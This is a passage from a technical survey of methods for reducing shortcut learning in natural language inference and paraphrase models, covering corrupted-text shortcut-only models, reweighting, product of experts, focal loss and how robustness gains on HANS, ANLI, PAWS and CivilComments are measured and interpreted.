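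Neither method can deal with a word that is both a shortcut and essential to the meaning. In MNLI, the words that DBR most strongly associates with contradiction are "not", "no" and "never". If "not" is masked in the bamboo-stick hypothesis, the blank could stand for "not" or "now". The correct answer depends on which it is, so a good model should change its prediction when the word is hidden, but a consistency loss penalises that change. The loss can make a model less likely to answer "contradiction" just because it sees "not", but it also teaches the model to rely less on negation where the answer depends on it.

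## Training against a model that sees only corrupted text

The training methods described so far give corrupted text to the model that people will eventually use. Researchers can instead train a separate model on text whose corruption destroys the meaning but keeps the shortcuts, so that this model can predict labels only from the shortcuts. They then train the main model on complete text and give less weight to the examples that the shortcut-only model gets right. A simpler method uses no second model and trains the main model to be uncertain whenever its input is corrupted.

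### Being unsure about meaningless text

Gupta and colleagues tried the simpler method with nine corruptions. Some rearranged words, others deleted, repeated or replaced them, and one used a crude translation system to produce word sequences typical of a label. Crowd workers judged 80% to 100% of the resulting sentences meaningless, compared with 8% of the originals. The researchers then trained RoBERTa further with a loss similar to the one Feng and colleagues had used on shortened texts. It rewards correct answers on ordinary items and uncertainty on corrupted ones.

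With a weight of 0.1 on uncertainty, RoBERTa kept its original answer for an average of 35% of corrupted items, about chance level for three labels. The figure had been about 72% on MNLI. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI items fell from 87.3% to 86.1%.

Making the model less confident in general did not have this effect. Three standard methods for correcting overconfidence brought RoBERTa's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy, but the model still gave the same answer for 80% to 82% of MNLI items after their words were rearranged.

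In a similar experiment by Sinha and colleagues, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, from 90.5% to 90.8%. The share of items for which it gave the correct label to at least one of 100 shuffled versions fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Random guessing would score close to 100% on this measure, so RoBERTa must have given almost all shuffled items the same label. It could still have been unsure, with nearly equal probabilities that slightly favoured that label each time.

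Neither result shows that the model relies less on shortcuts in normal text. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 47.0% on the first round of ANLI but fell from 27.1% to 25.8% on the second and from 26.8% to 24.3% on the third. As with visible masks, a model can learn to treat shuffled text separately and keep using all its shortcuts on normal text.

The model may also learn something specific to one kind of corruption. When Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa to label shuffled text as invalid, it detected over 99% of sorted or reversed text but only 33% of text with words deleted. When trained on deletions instead, it detected 94% of shuffled text.

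Cheng and Amiri (2024), in *FairFlow*, also corrupt the model's internal representations, for example by setting them to zero. They train the model to give every label the same probability on corrupted inputs and the correct label on intact ones. They also use a contrastive objective, which compares representations of different versions of an item, to make representations more robust.

### Removing the meaning and keeping the cue

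The shortcut-only approach requires a more selective corruption. Puli and colleagues define it with two quantities: x*, the features of a text that the task is about, and z, the shortcut. They consider a family of datasets of this form:

p_D(y, z, x*, x) = p(y, x*) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, x*)

Only the middle factor differs between datasets. The meaning is related to the label in the same way everywhere, while the link between shortcut and label can change. A semantic corruption is a rule T(x, δ) for which, in every dataset of the family,

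T(x, δ) is independent of x*, given z.

In other words, the corrupted text contains no information about the meaning beyond what the shortcut itself reveals.

Puli and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which entails the hypothesis "Bob speaks". Shuffling can turn it into "Jon speaks but Bob does not", which contradicts the hypothesis. Nobody can tell from the shuffled words alone which sentence was the original. But shuffling keeps "not" and the two words shared with the hypothesis, so a model can still use negation and word overlap as cues.

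In an artificial example that meets the definition exactly, each item consists of three numbers of equal size, one of which has the opposite sign from the other two. The label is the position of that number. The shortcut is that the numbers in the training data tend to be larger for higher labels. An item with label 3 might be (6, 6, −6). Shuffling it could give (−6, 6, 6), where the position of −6 no longer indicates the correct label but the size of the numbers still suggests 3.

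Masking can work in the same way when the label depends on a comparison. Suppose the label is whether two numbers have the same sign. If one number is hidden, the sign of the other doesn't help predict the label, but its size still might. Hiding the premise of an NLI item similarly prevents comparison with the hypothesis but leaves any cues in the hypothesis itself.

Real NLI data fit the definition less well, because the formula for the family implies that the shortcut and the meaning are independent for items with the same label. Negation violates this assumption because it is a cue that also carries meaning.

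### Why labelled data are not enough

Choosing a corruption requires some knowledge of the task. Puli and colleagues prove that some kind of extra knowledge is unavoidable. They show that for any learning algorithm, there is a family of datasets on which a predictor based on the meaning is always 90% accurate, but the algorithm, after training on one dataset, is at most 50% accurate on another (Theorem 1).

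The proof uses two cues with two possible values each. In terms of film reviews, suppose the wording and the director's name each point to the right label in 90% of the training reviews, independently for a given label. In one possible world, the wording stays 90% reliable everywhere and the reliability of the name varies. In another, the name stays reliable and the wording varies. The training data look identical in both worlds, but the best rule does not:

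| Rule | Wording 90% reliable, name always wrong | Name 90% reliable, wording always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the wording | 90% | 0% |
| Follow the name | 0% | 90% |

There are 16 possible rules for turning two such cues into a label. In the world where the wording is reliable, following the wording is the only rule that scores above 50% both when the name is always wrong and when it is always right. In the other world, the same rule scores 0% if the wording is always wrong. An algorithm given only the training data therefore cannot safely choose a rule.

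Earlier methods relied on people who had already identified the shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) studied questions about pictures, where the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. Its shortcut-only model saw only the type of question. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) points out that such methods assume the type of bias is known in advance. Corrupting the text instead requires knowing what the task depends on, such as word order, which is often easier to state.

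### Reweighting one item

The most direct way to use a shortcut-only model is to give each training item this weight:

weight = p(y) / p(y | T(x))

The numerator is how common the item's label is overall. The denominator is the probability that the shortcut-only model gives to that label. Take the contradiction about the woman selling bamboo sticks, with the words in each sentence shuffled:

1. The shortcut-only model receives the scrambled premise and a hypothesis such as "sticks for not woman her taking any a of money is".
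2. Because of "not", it gives contradiction a probability of 76%, and neutral and entailment 12% each. These figures are invented but close to the real proportions for negation words in MNLI.
3. A third of all items are contradictions, so the weight is 0.333/0.76 = 0.44.
4. The main model trains on the complete, unshuffled item, but its loss counts only 0.44 times as much as usual.

The MNLI hypothesis that relief money "was still not enough" also contains "not", but its label is neutral. With the same probabilities, its weight would be 0.333/0.12 = 2.78. Across 100 items with the cue, the weights balance the labels:

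| Label | Items | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 76 | 0.44 | 33.3 |
| Neutral | 12 | 2.78 | 33.3 |
| Entailment | 12 | 2.78 | 33.3 |

In the weighted data, "not" no longer predicts the label, so the main model gains nothing from relying on it alone.

Proposition 1 of Puli and colleagues limits how far this can go wrong. The ideal weight would be p(y)/p(y | z), from a model that knows the true shortcut. Let p⊥ be the data distribution with ideal weights and p_T the one with weights from corrupted text. Then:

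‖p⊥ − p_T‖₁ ≤ mε

ε² = average of [p(y | T(x, δ)) − p(y | z)]²

m² ≥ average of 1/p(y | T(x, δ))²

The averages are over p⊥ and the random choices δ. The distance on the left is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. ε measures how far the model trained on corrupted text is from a true shortcut-only model. If ε were 0.1 and m were 4, the distance would be at most 0.4, so no model's accuracy could differ by more than 20 percentage points between the two distributions.

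The proof subtracts one set of weights from the other and puts the difference over a common denominator. This leaves the gap between the two models' predictions divided by p(y | T(x, δ)), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the two factors. The gap is zero if the corruption removes the meaning but keeps everything in the shortcut that helps predict the label.

The factor m becomes large when the shortcut-only model is confidently wrong. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.1%, the item gets a weight of 333, so a few mislabelled items could dominate training. The larger practical problem is that nobody can calculate ε without knowing the shortcut, and the method is meant for cases where the shortcut is unknown.

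### Three other ways to use the shortcut-only model

**Product of experts.** Clark and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities during training and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1:

combined probability of y ∝ p(y | x) × b(y)

Here p is the main model and b is the shortcut-only model. The loss is computed from their combined probability, but it updates the main model only through p, and the main model is used alone after training. If the shortcut already gives the right answer, the combined probability is high, so the main model learns little from that example.

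The justification comes from Bayes' rule. If the cue and the rest of the item are independent for a given label, then:

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | rest) × p(y | cue) / p(y)

The shortcut-only model provides p(y | cue), so the main model can provide the other factor in the product by learning to predict y from the rest of the input. The factor p(y) makes no difference when all labels are equally common.

Clark and colleagues constructed a case in which the independence assumption fails. They added a token to the start of MNLI hypotheses that usually revealed the label, and another to the end that showed when the opening token was random. The shortcut-only model saw only the opening token. On items where that token was random, the main model learned to cancel out the shortcut-only model's predictions. Used alone, the main model then gave the label indicated by the token an average probability of 22.5%,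 compared with about 33% for an unbiased model, which means it treated the token as evidence against that label.

Their solution has the main model set the shortcut-only model's weight for each item. This raised the figure to 34.5%. However, the main model can learn to set that weight to zero on every item and use the shortcut itself, so they added a penalty to discourage this.

**Debiased focal loss.** Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, proposed versions of two methods that Puli and colleagues use, product of experts and debiased focal loss. The focal loss multiplies the main model's ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the shortcut-only model becomes more confident in the correct label:

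loss = −(1 − b(y))^γ log p(y | x)

A larger γ reduces the influence of easy items more sharply. The two models train at the same time and share word representations, but the shortcut-only model's errors do not change those representations.

**Just Train Twice** briefly trains an identification model, then includes several copies of each training item that this model misclassifies in the main model's training data. The original version trains the identification model on complete text and assumes that its early mistakes come from relying on shortcuts. But the model also learns some of the real task, so its mistakes include items that are just difficult. Puli and colleagues train it on corrupted text instead. In their NLI experiments, each misclassified item counted six times.

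The table compares the methods on the two items with "not", using the same invented probabilities. For the product of experts, the numbers measure how strongly training pushes an undecided main model towards the correct label. In ordinary training, this push would be 0.67. The numbers for the other methods are multipliers on the item's loss.

| | Bamboo sticks, contradiction | Relief money, neutral |
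|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 0.44 | 2.78 |
| Product of experts | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Just Train Twice | 1 | 6 |

All four methods shift training toward the item that contradicts the cue, but only reweighting is designed to make the cue and the label independent. Weights based on the correct label's probability can fail when a shortcut only rules out an answer. Clark and colleagues tested this with a token that almost never matched the true label. The shortcut-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% for nearly every item, so the weights, 1 − b(y), were nearly equal and helped little.

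### Results on HANS and on negation

Puli and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with shortcut-only models that saw either shuffled sentences or no premise. They tested the product of experts and the focal loss on HANS, which targets word-overlap cues. For Just Train Twice, they measured worst-group accuracy on MNLI, with groups defined by label and negation. For comparison, they gave shortcut-only models direct information about the overlap cues.

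| What the shortcut-only model saw | HANS, product of experts | HANS, focal loss | Worst group, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such model (ordinary training) | 63.6% | 63.6% | 67.9% |
| Known shortcuts | 66.3% | 69.3% | – |
| Complete text | – | – | 71.3% |
| Single words shuffled | 65.7% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
| Pairs shuffled | 66.0% | 68.5% | 71.9% |
| Groups of three shuffled | 66.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
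| Groups of four shuffled | 66.2% | 65.0% | 73.4% |
| Premise hidden | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.1% |

With groups of three words, the focal loss gained 4.8 points on HANS, or 84% of the gain from known shortcuts. The product of experts did about as well with shuffled text as with known shortcuts; the 0.4-point difference was smaller than the variation between the four training runs. These gains are useful for a method that uses no prior knowledge of word overlap, but the models still made many errors on HANS, where chance accuracy is 50%.

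Hiding the premise helped less because the overlap cue requires both sentences. A model that sees only "The doctor paid the actor" cannot detect whether all of these words also occur in the premise. It therefore cannot identify the examples that can be solved by overlap, and the main model keeps learning from them as usual. Shuffling keeps every word of both sentences, so the overlap remains. Shuffling in groups also keeps some shared phrases, which may help because HANS includes hypotheses that repeat a whole phrase from the premise.

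Shuffling single words gave worst-group accuracy 3 points higher than using complete text, though both gave lower average accuracy than ordinary training. The smaller differences in worst-group accuracy are hard to interpret. Just Train Twice with complete text scored 72.6% in its original study but 71.3% when Puli and colleagues repeated it, and this 1.3-point gap is larger than the 0.8 points that hiding the premise seems to add.

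The bound in Proposition 1 does not apply directly to any of these results, because the researchers tested reweighting only on images. In one task, which was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background was a misleading cue, accuracy was 68.0% with ordinary training, 86.9% with a shortcut-only model trained on shuffled image patches, and 87.2% when the background was known.

Two checks on the bird pictures suggest that the gain came from removing the meaning. When the background did not predict the type of bird, a model trained on shuffled 14-pixel patches scored only 58%, not far above chance, so the patches kept little of the bird's shape. With a model trained on intact pictures as the shortcut-only model, the main model scored below 70%. Puli and colleagues give no comparable figures for how much meaning remains in shuffled NLI sentences.

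### ANLI and rewritten items

The gains were much smaller on tests that do not target word overlap. The table shows accuracy on ANLI and on a set of NLI items in which people rewrote the premise or the hypothesis to change the correct label. The shortcut-only models received either shuffled groups of three words or no premise.

| | Ordinary training | Product of experts, shuffled | Focal loss, shuffled | Product of experts, no premise | Focal loss, no premise |
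|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 23.1% | 24.8% | 24.9% | 23.6% | 22.3% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 28.2% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 29.8% | 30.4% | 29.9% | 29.8% | 29.3% |
| Premise rewritten | 61.1% | 60.8% | 58.4% | 61.7% | 62.4% |
| Hypothesis rewritten | 76.5% | 76.1% | 72.7% | 75.6% | 76.1% |

With shuffled text, the product of experts raised accuracy by 1.7 points on the first round of ANLI and 1.0 on the second, and the focal loss raised it by 1.8 on the first. These differences are statistically significant, but all the models remained below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

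On the rewritten items, the focal loss with shuffled text averaged 65.5%, 3.3 points below the 68.8% from ordinary training, although the same setting gained 4.8 points on HANS. Puli and colleagues describe the methods as performing on par with or better than BERT trained directly on rewritten items, which scored 66.2%. Ordinary training on MNLI is the fairer comparison, because MNLI provides nearly 400,000 training items and the model trained on rewritten items had only about 7,000.

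A possible reason is that the focal loss gave less weight to some items that can legitimately be solved from shuffled words. Rewriting an item often changes just one or two words, so a main model that had learned less about individual word meanings would do worse on the rewritten items. Hiding the premise removes more of the meaning and did not cause this drop in performance.

### Too much meaning or too little shortcut

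The method can fail if the corrupted text keeps some of its meaning. A shuffled NLI item may still contain "sleeping" in one sentence and "awake" in the other, and using those words to answer "contradiction" is not a shortcut. If the shortcut-only model gives that answer a probability of 95%, reweighting reduces the item's weight to 0.35, and the main model learns less from words it should use. If the corruption removed nothing, the weights would eliminate the association between the label and the entire text.

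Some evidence suggests that this happens in NLI. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled text and tested it on ordinary MNLI items. It reached about 97% of the accuracy of a model trained on ordinary text, which they attribute to spurious correlations in the data. But the words of two sentences also contain a lot of legitimate information about how the sentences are related, so a model trained on shuffled text probably relies only partly on shortcuts.

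The corruption can also destroy the shortcut, as hiding the premise does with word overlap, but this is usually less harmful. If the corrupted text contains no information, the shortcut-only model can only predict how common each label is. Reweighting then gives every example a weight of 1, and the main model gets ordinary training. A corruption that removes one shortcut and keeps another protects against only the one it keeps.

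Even a perfect shortcut-only model identifies only the items that a shortcut could solve. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) tested the common assumption that the main model will use a shortcut whenever one is available, and found that this does not hold in general on MNLI and another well-known dataset. Down-weighting all such items may therefore discard examples from which the main model was learning the task properly.

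### Choosing the strength with test-like data

The method also requires choosing the size of the shuffled groups. For the HANS experiments, Puli and colleagues chose the size that worked best on 1,000 items from the HANS training set, which were not in the test set but were designed around the same shortcuts. For Just Train Twice, they chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation items labelled by whether they contained a negation word. So although training didn't use the shortcut labels, the choice of model still depended on them.

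Every group size beat ordinary training on HANS, so choosing the group size on HANS does not explain the whole gain, but it does affect how large the gain is. With the focal loss, the improvement ranged from 1.4 points for groups of four to 4.9 for pairs, so a researcher without HANS-like items might have chosen a much less effective setting. The settings chosen on HANS also did not carry over well to the rewritten items.

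Clark and colleagues faced the same problem in setting the strength of the penalty that stops the main model from ignoring the shortcut-only model. They tuned it on the test set, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. They suggest tuning on validation data with a related but not identical change in the cue, but none of their datasets had any. Such data would also allow a stricter test of corruption. For example, one could choose the group size on items where negation misleads and then measure accuracy on HANS.

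### Shortcut-only models for newer systems

Recent work applies the idea to larger models and to reinforcement learning, but usually builds the shortcut-only model from a known shortcut. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos of colliding objects. Some questions ask what would happen if an object were missing. In 74% of the training questions, removing the object made no difference to the answer, so a model could answer by describing the original video. After standard reinforcement learning on 1,000 items, accuracy on questions that required real inference fell from 73.9% to 63.1%.

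To counter this, the researchers trained a shortcut-only model on questions that the original video answers, which they identified from exact records of the collisions. They then rewarded the main model for correct answers and for differing from the shortcut-only model:

objective = reward for correct answers + β × KL(main model ‖ shortcut-only model)

KL measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. The main model could increase it by wording its reasoning differently while following the same shortcut, so a gain in accuracy is better evidence of improvement than a higher KL. The main model reached 79.1% on the collision questions, 14.2 points more than with standard reinforcement learning.

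A common shortcut in reward models is to prefer longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a separate model to predict the reward from an answer's length. The reward model then learns to match human preferences while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with those predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the length model keeps up with changes in the reward model. *DynaCF* (2026) notes that many remedies for reward models depend on fixed rules or predefined shortcuts, and calls for methods that diagnose a model's shortcuts during training.

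In a small study, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) reduced the weight of SNLI items whenever a hypothesis-only model was confident, whether or not it was right. Agreement with that model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%. The exact formula matters because this one also reduces the weight of items where the hypothesis-only model is confidently wrong, which are the ones that teach a model not to follow the shortcut.

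## Telling a gain in robustness from a shift of accuracy between test sets

A higher score on HANS or PAWS may mean that a model relies less on a shortcut, or only that it gives the shortcut's answer less often overall. The second change raises accuracy on items where that answer is wrong but lowers it on items where that answer is right.

### Answering "entailment" less often

Half of the items in HANS, the word-overlap test, are entailed. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) reports that BERT trained on MNLI labelled 99.2% of the entailed items correctly but only 12.9% of the others. Suppose BERT needed a higher entailment score before it answered "entailment", and nothing else about it changed. The table shows the effect, along with an invented model that cannot tell the two halves apart. In the last two rows, BERT's scores for the two halves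 are assumed to follow bell curves of the same width.

| | Entailed items | Other items | Average | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ability, answers "entailment" 95% of the time | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| No ability, answers "entailment" 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| BERT as measured | 99% | 13% | 56% | 1.28 |
| BERT with a higher threshold | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 |
| BERT with the best threshold | 74% | 74% | 74% | 1.28 |

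The model with no ability gains 35 points on one half and loses 35 on the other. BERT has some ability, so a new threshold alone could raise its average by 18 points. The last column measures how well a model tells the halves apart, wherever its threshold lies:

separation = z(share of entailed items called "entailment") − z(share of other items called "entailment")

Here z converts a share to a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For BERT, the result is z(99.2%) − z(87.1%) = 2.41 − 1.13 = 1.28. AUC, which also doesn't depend on the threshold, would be about 0.82 in all three BERT rows.

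A better threshold can be useful, but it does not require any new understanding. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary text, where high overlap usually goes with entailment.

### Duplicates and non-duplicates

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found such a shift in paraphrase detection. They trained BERT on the question pairs of QQP and tested it on PAWS. Each of their three methods used a shortcut-only model whose only input was word overlap. The first was the product of experts, and the second was the variant in which the main model sets the shortcut-only model's weight. The third, confidence regularisation, trains BERT to copy the probabilities of another BERT model, which are flatter on examples where the shortcut-only model favours the right label.

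The separation in the last column is calculated from the two PAWS scores.

| | QQP, duplicates | QQP, others | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, others | PAWS, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% | 0.57 |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% | 0.55 |
| Product of experts, variable weight | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% | 0.56 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% | 0.49 |

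The product of experts gained 40 points on non-duplicates and lost 26 on duplicates, but separation hardly changed. All three methods made BERT answer "duplicate" less often, but judging by separation, none made it better at recognising which PAWS pairs mean the same thing. They also lowered its accuracy on ordinary QQP duplicates.

Most PAWS pairs are non-duplicates, so such a shift raises overall accuracy. The PAWS gains described earlier for HiddenCut and DBR are gains in overall accuracy and could have the same cause. A model that always answered "non-duplicate" would have beaten all of those scores.

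QQP may have too few examples left to learn from once a method discounts the easy ones. The overlap model could solve almost 80% of the training items, and it gave the right label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% for MNLI. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, overall PAWS accuracy reached 77.05% with confidence regularisation and 71.63% with ordinary training.

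### Effective robustness

A model can also do better on an out-of-distribution test because it is a better model in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore introduced effective robustness:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − accuracy predicted from the in-distribution score

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the scores of many ordinarily trained models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are strongly correlated across many models and image datasets, though not in every case.

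In this invented example, ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the ordinary test have 50% accuracy on the shifted test, and each additional point on the ordinary test comes with two more points on the shifted test.

| | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, ordinary training | 85% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| New method A | 80% | 55% | 50% | 5 |
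| New method B | 75% | 47% | 40% | 7 |

The larger model has the highest score on the shifted test but no effective robustness. Method B has the highest effective robustness, but an ordinary model with 80% accuracy scores higher on both tests. A useful method should therefore raise the score on the shifted test as well as effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues recommend.

HANS is a difficult case because ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of HANS accuracy. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT on MNLI five times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on non-entailed word-overlap items in HANS averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. A line fitted to such scores would have a wide margin of error.

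A method can give a positive result on both counts and still lower average accuracy. In the MNLI experiments of Puli and colleagues, Just Train Twice with shuffled words gained 6.4 points in worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.7%. Suppose the worst group is the same for both models and makes up 1% of the test set, which is close to its usual share. Out of 10,000 items, the new model then gets about 6 more right in that group and about 276 fewer right elsewhere.

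If accuracy within and outside the group stayed the same, the new model would be the better choice only where the group made up more than about 30% of the text. The value of the trade depends on how much the link between cue and label changes, as with the director's name in the film-review example. Someone who cares about the group for its own sake, for example because it represents certain people, may accept the trade at a much lower share.

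### Gains from a sham treatment

A training method can be compared with a sham version that lacks its supposed active ingredient, as in medical trials. In visual question answering, the methods HINT and SCR train a model to rely on the parts of a picture that people marked as important. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) replaced each importance score s with 1 − s, so that training favoured the irrelevant parts. The results were within 0.3% of those with the relevant parts, so the gains need not have come from relying on the relevant parts.

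Utama and colleagues ran a similar control on HANS. Their full method raised BERT's score from 61.1% to 69.1%. Training BERT to copy another BERT model's probabilities, without any information about shortcuts, raised it to 64.4%. About two fifths of the gain therefore came from general regularisation.

Puli and colleagues ran controls on images but had no comparable control for NLI. On the waterbird task, reweighting with shuffled patches raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%, while reweighting with random noise reached 82.0% and with random crops 73.7%. With Just Train Twice, however, noise gave 71.0%, slightly below ordinary training. Noise may remove the bird's shape but keep the colour of the background, so it is not necessarily an inert control in this task.

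### Removing a pattern without changing the answer

*UNMASK*, released in August 2026, tests more directly whether a model uses a shortcut. Unlike random dropping or shuffling, it rewrites items so that their meaning stays the same. For MNLI, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o proposes patterns and writes the checkable rules described earlier. Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty rules.
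2. A program applies the rules to 5,000 items and keeps patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the sample. The ten highest-scoring ones move on.
3. For each pattern, the program checks whether the trained model gives the associated label too often when that label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o rewrites items to remove the pattern. The program confirms that it is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new item without seeing the intended label.
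5. The program compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after the rewrite.

The effect of a pattern is the average of this difference:

effect = p(label | rewritten item) − p(label | original item)

A pattern counts as a shortcut the model uses if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Nine of the ten patterns met both conditions for BERT, and six did for RoBERTa. The table lists five of them, with the effects for BERT.

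| Pattern | Associated label | Effect, in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.9 | both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.4 | neither |

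BERT may well use the last pattern too, which had the strongest link to a label in the data. The pattern's effect on BERT was nearly as large as that of negation, but the test had only 27 pairs of items and a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The failure to detect one is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that a model need not use a pattern that is strongly linked to a label.

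The rewrites also don't always preserve the correct answer. A reviewer checked 50 accepted NLI rewrites and found that five had changed it, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". A model that understood every sentence would change its answer on those items. If a tenth of all rewrites changed the correct label, the average probability could fall by up to 10 points even if the model used no shortcut, which is as large as several of the effects in the table.

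Other errors can make the measured effect too small. In one rewritten item, about temples in Nepal, "no one knows" became "cannot" and "unknown". The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program counted the negation as gone, although a model that reacts to negation could still have used it. When an item contains several patterns, the rewrite usually removes them together, so the effect of any single pattern is uncertain.

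In film reviews, the search found words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which correlate with a label because they express the reviewer's opinion. Rewriting reviews to remove these words but keep the opinion changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as a shortcut. The method therefore does not flag every strong association, although it is probably easier to rewrite a review without changing its correct label than to do the same for an NLI example.

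### Which half of HANS improved

A training method can use the same rules to identify items that contain a shortcut. A product of experts with extra weights that balance each pattern across labels gave the best result on HANS. It raised BERT's average by 12.58 points and RoBERTa's by 4.08, while BERT's ordinary MNLI accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the untreated model's. LEACE, which erases the patterns from a model's internal representations, did much worse.

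In the table, the scores for entailed items follow from the other two columns, because HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed items.

| | Other items | Entailed items | Average | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 52.4% | 0.90 |
| BERT, weighted product of experts | 36.5% | 93.5% | 65.0% | 1.17 |
| BERT, LEACE | 40.1% | 74.6% | 57.3% | 0.41 |
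| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 50.5% | 98.5% | 74.5% | 2.18 |
| RoBERTa, weighted product of experts | 61.7% | 95.4% | 78.6% | 1.98 |
| RoBERTa, LEACE | 72.4% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 1.14 |

The paper states that every method except LEACE kept more than 97% accuracy on entailed items, but its averages imply 93.5% and 95.4% for the weighted product of experts, which contradicts that claim. By either account, LEACE lost a good deal of its accuracy on entailed items, while the other methods kept most of theirs.

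RoBERTa's gain looks like a change of threshold, since its separation did not improve. That separation would be no higher than before even if accuracy on entailed items were 97%. BERT's separation rose, but a new threshold alone would have brought its average to about 63%. This estimate is rough, because separation is very sensitive to small errors when a score is close to 100%. The AUC for each model would show whether its gain came from more than a new threshold.

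The results also depend heavily on the random seed. With an unweighted product of experts, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed word-overlap items was 37%, 51% and 75% in three runs. Three simpler ways of finding shortcuts each scored about 40% with one seed, so this comparison cannot show that the elaborate search was better.

BERT showed little sign of a broader gain. On SNLI, it scored 80.1% after ordinary training and 80.0% with the weighted product of experts. With the unweighted version, it scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% on the three rounds of ANLI. These scores are below chance and almost identical to those Puli and colleagues reported for ordinarily trained BERT.

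### When the ranking of methods reverses

*UNMASK* also used CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The researchers divided it into 16 groups, each pairing one of the two labels with one of eight identities, such as Muslim or black. Last-layer retraining, which adjusts only a model's final layer on data balanced for each pattern, had the highest worst-group accuracy on CivilComments but nearly the lowest on MNLI.

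| BERT, worst-group accuracy | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Weighted product of experts | 73.2% | 64.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 37.9% | 71.8% |

The hardest MNLI group has only 87 items, but the differences are too large for the small sample to explain the reversal. The paper suggests that the final layer alone cannot correct patterns spread over three labels, whereas mentions of identity all push a model towards one label, "toxic". Results can also reverse between models, as when Just Train Twice raised BERT's HANS score by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0.

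On CivilComments, the researchers used the unweighted product of experts to compare training on the patterns from their own search with training on those from the three simpler searches. For all eight identities, their version was more accurate on non-toxic comments, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic ones, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. This means it wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mention these groups but missed more abuse aimed at them.

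The method's average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.64%, compared with 77.67% for ordinary training. Its worst-group accuracy was 7 points higher, so it had redistributed errors without reducing them overall. That may be what a moderator wants, but readers couldn't tell from the worst-group accuracy alone which groups had lost accuracy.

### Cues that a model still needs

Many gains fail to carry over because the cue is also part of the task. Joshi and colleagues describe a cue by two probabilities:

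- Necessity: given an item that has the cue and the label, how likely is the correct label to change if the cue is replaced?
- Sufficiency: given an item that has neither, how likely is adding the cue to produce the label?

A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency, since changing "Spielberg" does not make a review more or less positive. "Not" has high necessity but low sufficiency for contradiction. If a premise says that a difference compounds over time, the hypothesis that it "will not grow" contradicts the premise, and deleting "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to other items often produces a label other than contradiction. Word overlap is similar, because replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually breaks an entailment.

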